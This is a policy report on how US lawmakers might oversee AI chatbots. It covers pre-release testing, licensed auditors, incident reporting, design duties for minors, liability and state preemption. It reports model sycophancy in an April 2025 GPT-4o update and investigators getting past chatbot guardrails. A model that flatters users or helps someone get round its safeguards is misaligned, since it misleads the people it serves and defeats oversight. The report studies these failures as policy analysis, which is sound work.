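Several American bills would give online services a "duty of care" to prevent harm to minors. One of them, the KIDS Act, passed the House in June 2026. Ambrose's strongest objection is that "harm" is subjective and that the duty could lead to censorship. A company that fears a lawsuit might block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, for adults as well as children. She cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, so a broad block could affect many young people.

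She also complains of overly broad definitions. The original version of one federal bill on AI companions would have covered Siri, which was not designed as one. With nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states, a company could face many such definitions at once.

Legislators can avoid part of this problem by regulating how companies test and report instead of what a chatbot may say. For example, requiring companies to publish error rates doesn't ban any answer. But the error rate depends on how someone defines an error, and on a subject such as euthanasia that definition is political. An outside standard is easiest to defend where nearly everyone agrees on the right outcome, as when a child asks how to hurt herself.

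Free expression is also at risk when providers set the limits. They already decide what more than a billion people can discuss with their products, and users have little recourse against a refusal. Limits set by a government are more dangerous in one respect, because people can switch providers more easily than they can move to another country.

### Captured or politically directed regulators

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lehane described conditions that favour it in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). He said that companies need light regulation and government contracts, and that the government needs AI systems. He concluded that the two might need a new public-private hybrid to manage them. A sceptic could conclude that an agency will find it hard to punish companies its government depends on.

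Officials can also misuse oversight for political ends. They can suppress an embarrassing test result or use safety powers against a company that has annoyed them. The unpublished NIST study and the dispute over Fable 5's suspension both raised such suspicions, though neither proved them.

People who favour outside oversight can answer that leaving companies to check themselves is worse. They are right that such checks lack independence, but a captured agency can do damage that a company can't, by giving a weak product official approval. Lehane's remedy is "democratically accountable standards" with independent verification. How well it would work depends on who pays the verifiers and whether they can publish without permission.

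### Small firms, open models and foreign services

The cost of complying with a rule usually falls hardest on small companies. A $2 million audit would take 4 per cent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $50 million, but 0.004 per cent at one with revenue of $50 billion. A rule could therefore drive smaller competitors out of the market without making anyone safer.

Lehane would exempt startups and small developers. That answers the complaint about cost, but small companies can also have weak guardrails. Character.AI is far from the frontier, and its role-play characters gave some of the most worrying advice on record. A size exemption makes sense for rules about biological weapons, which concern the most capable models, but much less sense for rules about conversations with children.

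The exemption matters because people who want to misuse a chatbot can go to the least careful provider. Lehane wants public standards to replace what he calls a "fragmented system of private governance". A common minimum could strengthen safeguards at the weakest services, which a careful company cannot do for its rivals.

However, strict rules may push people towards open-weight models or foreign services that no domestic regulator controls. Lehane himself warns against rules that drive innovation overseas. How many users would leave depends on how noticeable the rules are. Few people would switch because their provider had to hire an auditor, but many might if they had to show a passport before asking about drugs. The most determined users would leave in either case, and since open-weight models trail by only months, oversight of ChatGPT would not hold them back for long. Oversight would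 still benefit a teenager who uses the app already on her phone.

### Two arguments with a missing premise

Some people go straight from a successful jailbreak to a demand for restrictions:

1. A determined user can get past the guardrails of a public chatbot.
2. Someone who gets past them can obtain help with serious harm.
3. Therefore the public should have less access.

GAO's tests support the first premise and, for its two scenarios, the second. But the conclusion also requires a third premise, that restricting access would prevent more harm than it causes and would work better than the other available measures. That depends on how much the model adds to what people can find elsewhere, and on who loses access.

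The missing premise is sometimes plausible. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could materially help expert teams develop biological weapons, so there is a good case for keeping that capability from the public. The premise looks doubtful for the June suspension of Fable 5, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could produce the same code. It would be very hard to defend in the case of a ban on chatbots that answer questions about household chemicals.

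Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same failures:

1. Determined users always get through.
2. Therefore guardrails are pointless.

The premise is stronger than the evidence supports, because testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newest classifiers. Even if it were true, the argument would also depend on the assumption that a guardrail is worth having only if it stops the most determined people.

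Suppose 1,000 people look for dangerous help. 600 give up after one refusal, another 300 give up after an hour, and 100 get past the guardrail. Those 100 are probably more dangerous than the rest, so stopping nine in ten people prevents less than nine-tenths of the harm. If the 100 would cause half the total harm, the guardrail still prevents the other half, provided the people who gave up don't go elsewhere. The argument also leaves out people in crisis, who need protection and mostly aren't trying to get past the guardrail.

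### Comparisons with other products

EPIC compares chatbots with airbags as well as chargers. The airbag comparison works well for responsibility, because a driver doesn't have to understand an airbag to hold its maker to account. It works less well for testing, because engineers can say exactly what an airbag should do in a crash, while the same chatbot answer may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. Unlike drivers, some chatbot users also spend hours trying to make the product fail. But AI companies can replace a faulty model for everyone within a day or so, which no carmaker can do with airbags.

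Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) surveyed 2,840 voters about several industries and found that 57 per cent wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 61 per cent for pharmaceuticals and 47 per cent for airlines. The results show how much regulation voters want, but not what kind. Unlike a medicine, which treats particular illnesses and stays the same after approval, a chatbot has countless uses and its maker may change it next month. A harmful conversation may also be known only to the user and the provider, while a plane crash is public.

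Ambrose argues that mental health chatbots should not have to meet a higher standard than human therapists. She praises a Utah law that requires these chatbots to pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. That target is sensible for a single conversation, but a fault in a popular model can recur in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, while a therapist's bad habit affects a few dozen patients.

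OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaks of a "defenders window" in cyber security, a limited time in which AI can help defenders repair systems before attackers get equally powerful tools. Lehane borrows the idea to argue that legislators have a similar window. The comparison is a reason to act quickly, but a law written in a hurry may not fix anything, whereas a software repair fixes a known flaw.

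### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans say they want outside rules. In Verasight's June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent supported having the most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". The second question is easy to agree with because it doesn't say how large the risk must be, and every powerful model poses some risk.

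In a Quinnipiac poll in late September, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. But most people would hardly notice slower development, and neither pollster mentioned more refusals, identity checks or higher prices in its question.

Support for more AI regulation in the United States is broad but differs by party. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in favour in October. Overall support was 66 per cent, only six points higher than in December 2025, so most of the demand existed before the summer's incidents with AI agents. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little"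 to regulate AI. Support extends beyond the United States. Social Europe describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority for generative AI.

Trump's concern about China has some public support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent thought it important to stay competitive with China, while 81 per cent put safety ahead of innovation, according to 최's Korean report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want the country to develop AI faster than China but also want development to slow down, which is possible only if China slows down too.

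Americans agree much less about who should oversee AI. Fox News asked registered voters versions of that question in *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In October, the University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters in that state for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

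| Poll | What the question asked | Companies | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | 28% | 61% (states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%) | Not an option |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be responsible for AI safety | 43% | 28% | 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility (more than one answer possible) | 54% | Federal 51%, states 39% | Not reported |
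| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a dispute over safety | 16% | 49% | Not an option |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Whether government should do more, or companies regulate themselves | Not reported | Nearly 70% | Not an option |

The polls covered different groups, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the variation in their results. People can hold a company responsible for making its product safe and still want someone else to inspect it. When Verasight asked who should win a dispute, only 16 per cent chose the companies, though 35 per cent weren't sure. Julie Durham, a Republican in Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that both the companies and the government "need to be accountable".

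In Verasight's June poll, 43 per cent of respondents thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation mainly served the companies, while 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found in January that 63 per cent of registered voters also lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Distrust of both may be why Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

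Few voters want Washington alone to regulate AI. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, while 70 per cent would let them keep some authority, at least until Congress acts.

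## Which form of oversight would address which failure?

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, but members had proposed many ways to oversee AI companies. Some would apply before a company releases a model, others only after someone is hurt. A test that would catch a badly trained chatbot may not stop a company from ignoring a warning.

### Testing before release

If models needed approval before release, a developer would submit each finished model to a government agency. Testers would measure what the model can do without its guardrails, then attack the guardrails and compare the results with a pass mark. The agency would approve the model, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. A developer whose model was refused could fix it and apply again.

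One Senate bill comes close to this. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or the model's parameters on request, and could not release a model if they refused. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

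The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it employs scientists with security clearances who can judge whether an AI's answers are dangerous. Their expertise is much less useful for judging how a chatbot talks to a teenager in despair. Senator Mark Warner would put NIST, the federal standards agency, in charge of the testing instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His proposed SAFE AI Act would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, which could hinder honest testers unless the final text exempts them.

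The main weakness of testing before release is that the agency has to decide in advance what to look for, so the tests may be too narrow. The pass mark is also hard to set. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so an agency that required systems to have no universal jailbreaks would have refused them all.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let developers release models without permission. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and renew it every 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the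 order.

Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. In June the government used export controls against Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of its concern. Had the bill applied, Anthropic would have received the preliminary basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The government might still have been able to use export controls by citing a different danger.

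### Auditors with a licence

The bill's main innovation is a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee these auditors, and the system would work like this:

1. An organisation applies for a licence. It submits a plan of its tests and methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed auditor and opens its unredacted documents, systems and staff to it. The rule applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.
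3. At least every six months, the auditor reports to the government and the developer simultaneously on whether the safeguards are adequate and what needs correcting.
4. The developer replies within 14 days, and the auditor has seven days to judge the reply. The developer also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
5. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk alerts the Secretary within 72 hours.

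A wider group of developers would also need a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The licensed auditors would judge whether those frameworks are good enough, so a company could not satisfy the auditors just by keeping weak promises.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. There is no agreed way to do that, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

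The biggest weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor. For the annual audit, the bill bans any financial interest between the two and any payment that depends on the result. Even so, an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. GAO would report each year on whether the licensed auditors are independent.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing auditors can keep improving their methods and that the government can revoke their licences if their work proves inadequate. FAI, a think tank that also supports it, points to industry specialists' greater expertise. The threat of revocation is useful if bad work comes to light, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor could have the same clean record as a careful one for years. The bill also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct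 caused death or serious injury, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for ordinary carelessness.

The bill would do little about the more common failures. It covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines about as narrowly as California's SB 53 does, so auditors would not have to examine a chatbot that flatters its users or tells one to ignore their psychiatrist.

### A minimum standard and unannounced tests

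SaferAI found that no company framework set a measurable target for its safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has proposed a minimum that a regulator could start from.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 1.0 of this standard, which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of certain common jailbreaks can reliably make it give usable help with these. Several developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly, so companies would not have to invent anything.

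A model that fails the standard has an easy bypass that better engineering could have prevented, though a model that meets it may still be insecure. A legal minimum of this kind would improve guardrails most at the services where they are weakest. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks and defences change. Until it does, a company could train its model to resist the listed attacks but leave it open to new ones, which is the main way such a standard would fail.

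A standard is more useful if someone checks the product people use. An agency would open ordinary accounts, as GAO did, and test the product unannounced, using both deliberate attempts to bypass its guardrails and honest conversations between the product and simulated vulnerable users. It would report the failures to the company, wait for repairs and test again with new questions. It could publish the results but withhold the methods.

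The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra audit at any time, for example to check a promised correction. The company would know about the audit, though, and could prepare.

Unannounced testing depends on qualified staff, and many governments don't have them. Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to apply an AI law effectively, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Without such staff, an agency may ask a chatbot only simple questions and mistake a good refusal for a strong guardrail.

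### Reports of incidents

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life was in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the Under Secretary would be required to read only the developers' reports.

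An ordinary jailbreak would not count. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would also require developers to report failures of critical safeguards, which might cover a bypass like GAO's.

SB 796, a Virginia bill that JCOTS reviewed, addresses the harms that families have sued over. Chatbot operators with at least 500,000 monthly users would have 15 days to tell the state's attorney general about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency that they know is linked to their product. They would also have to try to alert emergency services within 24 hours when a user shows signs of a mental health crisis. At the rate OpenAI has estimated for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, operators would send about 1,500 alerts a week for every million users, some of them false alarms.

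Under-reporting is the usual weakness of such laws. A company can report only what it knows, so a company that looks harder for problems has more to report. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not searching conversations for psychological distress, so they might have had little to report. JCOTS suggests that Virginia also collect figures from its community mental health services on crises linked to digital products, which would give the state a count that does not depend on the companies.

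None of these rules would clearly have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because nobody had yet been hurt. Covering such a case would require a separate duty to report credible threats, with a threshold high enough that companies would not report every violent story to the police.

### Design duties for products that minors use

JCOTS recommends that a chatbot law follow six principles:

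1. Reduce extreme harms for all users.
2. Regulate design features instead of content.
3. Require transparency and accountability.
4. Give users choices, starting from protective default settings.
5. Review what the law achieves.
6. Involve the people it affects, including young people.

Operators would have to provide a crisis protocol, a break reminder every two hours and an easy way to leave a conversation. The default model would flatter less, avoid presenting itself as human and refuse sexual or romantic conversations. Adults could change these settings. On accounts for minors, the intimate features would be off by default and parents would get controls.

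These duties would apply to general chatbots as well as products sold as companions, because JCOTS found that both can cause the same emotional harms. That avoids arguments about whether ChatGPT is a companion. At the federal level, the KIDS Act would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.

Regulating design reduces the risk of censorship but doesn't remove it, since a rule against flattery still concerns the content of a model's replies. The duties can also conflict. JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts keep no data between chats, which protects their privacy, but OpenAI's safety summaries depend on context from earlier chats. Lawmakers would have to make an exception for these summaries or accept weaker safety protection.

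JCOTS acknowledges that there is little scientific evidence that any individual feature causes harm across the population, and proposes a review of the first year's data. It is more concerned about enforcement. State laws use phrases such as "reasonable efforts", and without a technical agency to define them, a company can decide for itself what is reasonable.

### Liability and insurance

In a liability case, an injured person sues and tries to prove that the company caused the harm. If the claim succeeds, the company pays. Liability is the only one of these instruments designed to compensate the victim. It can also expose warnings the company ignored, because the court can order the company to hand over internal records, including messages it would never publish.

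Legislators could also require AI companies to carry insurance, as drivers must. An insurer that expects a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million claim has to charge at least $10 million a year. If better guardrails halve that chance, the premium can fall by $5 million, so the company benefits from improving them before anyone sues. But insurers have very few past claims to estimate such risks from, so they might refuse to cover the worst risks or charge careful and careless companies much the same.

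The main problem is that courts are slow. By the time a case ends, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times, and the victim may have settled in private. The bills so far are also narrow. Two federal proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Chris Murphy) and the CLAIM Act (Trahan), would let people sue over hacking by AI agents but would not help the family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot. Virginia's SB 796 would let people harmed by a violation sue, with punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or recklessly.

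### Which instrument fits which failure

The ratings in this table are this report's own. They assume that each instrument covers the relevant kind of harm and has competent staff, which several of the bills would not ensure. "Prevent" means the instrument would probably have stopped much of the harm. "Detect" means it would probably have revealed the failure to someone outside the company. "Compensate" means victims would have had a realistic claim for money.

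| Instrument | Deliberate bypass | Vulnerable user not protected | Limit set wrongly | Warning not acted on | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with power to refuse | Prevent the easier bypasses | Prevent some harm | Prevent, if the test measures the right thing | Little effect | Prevent, but only before publication |
| Licensed independent auditors | Detect | Detect | Detect | Detect | Little effect |
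| Minimum safeguard standard | Prevent the easier bypasses | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Unannounced tests of live products | Detect | Detect | Detect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Compulsory incident reports | Detect, if the company notices | Detect | Detect | Possibly prevent, if the duty covers threats | Little effect |
| Design duties for minors | Little effect | Prevent some harm to minors | Prevent, where the limit concerns minors | Little effect | Little effect |
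| Liability with insurance | Compensate | Compensate | Compensate | Compensate | Little effect |

Auditors do well in the table because they can read internal documents. An auditor who read Meta's chatbot rules would have found the passage on romantic conversations with children, and one who sampled closed accounts might have questioned OpenAI's decision on Tumbler Ridge. But the FRONTIER Act defines risk so narrowly that auditors would have had no duty to look at either the rules or the accounts.

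Hardly any form of oversight works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An emergency order under the bill would cover altered versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else with a copy could keep using it. An agency with the power to refuse approval could prevent the model's publication, but only if the developer was within its jurisdiction, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

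### The GPT-4o update and the GAO tests

Testing before release might easily have missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. An agency testing whether the model would help with weapons would have found nothing unusual. If it had relied on users' reactions, as OpenAI did, it would have concluded that the new version was better. The FRONTIER Act might not have required a new risk report either, because it requires one for a new model or for a significant change that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and a change of tone would be unlikely to qualify.

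An agency with a sycophancy test could have caught the problem. It would still have needed to set a limit on flattery, since even the version that OpenAI restored was too sycophantic. Regular live tests would have been most useful here. By running the same conversations on each version, an outsider could have shown that the flattery was growing before April and persisted after the rollback.

The companies say they have improved their products since GAO's bypasses. OpenAI replayed GAO's old requests, but that can't show whether new attempts would fail. A better check would have new investigators try both scenarios on the current versions of all four platforms, with the same 12-hour limit.

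Twenty attempts at each scenario on each platform would make 160 attempts and take up to 1,920 hours, about one person's working year. If investigators succeeded in ten of 20 attempts before a repair and one of 20 after it, the improvement would be clear. If all 20 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would take about 60 attempts without a success. It is therefore feasible for an agency to find out whether a repair made a large difference, but proving that a guardrail almost never fails takes much more work.

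The FRONTIER Act would probably not have required its auditors to run this check. The bill covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, but only if that help is not publicly available. GAO's scenarios do not appear to have involved such weapons, and GAO said the information it obtained was not new.

### The dispute over state laws

A federal law could also stop states from using some of these instruments. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

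The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still protect minors and enforce general consumer law, so the bill would leave most state chatbot laws in place. Another federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block state laws on the matters it covers, including crisis referrals and break reminders for minors.

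On 19 November Trahan changed her proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her revised summary calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

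A federal floor would replace California's 15-day deadline for incident reports with the bill's 72 hours, while a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule. The comparison is harder if a state allows a week but also requires companies to report serious jailbreaks, because its law would be slower but broader than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If Congress leaves that decision to the courts, companies may wait years to learn which rule applies.

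Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his complaint, which identifies a real conflict, that some laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. CCIA's claim that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker because it rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread.

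Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This is a sensible division. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so conflicting state rules on training would be expensive and add little safety. Nobody yet knows which chatbot rules protect teenagers best, and different state laws would let researchers compare them. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026.

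### What the new Congress has announced

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

According to Crowell & Moring, Ted Lieu plans to push a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. Ro Khanna reportedly wants to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and is now entering the House, proposes independently verified safety standards, whistleblower protections and fines. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents.

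Most of these plans concern catastrophes and uncontrolled agents. They would be less help to a user in crisis or to someone whose warning a company has ignored.

The Democrats have not agreed on who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose one to protect their own authority.

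President Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. To override him, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Even without a veto, most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a modest Republican bill, Fiefia's proposal for public safety plans, child protection plans and incident reports.

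Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. Democrats have signalled that they will examine how these companies disclose safety incidents, and from January their committee chairs will be able to subpoena internal records. They could ask who approved a chatbot's rules on children, or how many accounts a company closed for violent content without telling the police.
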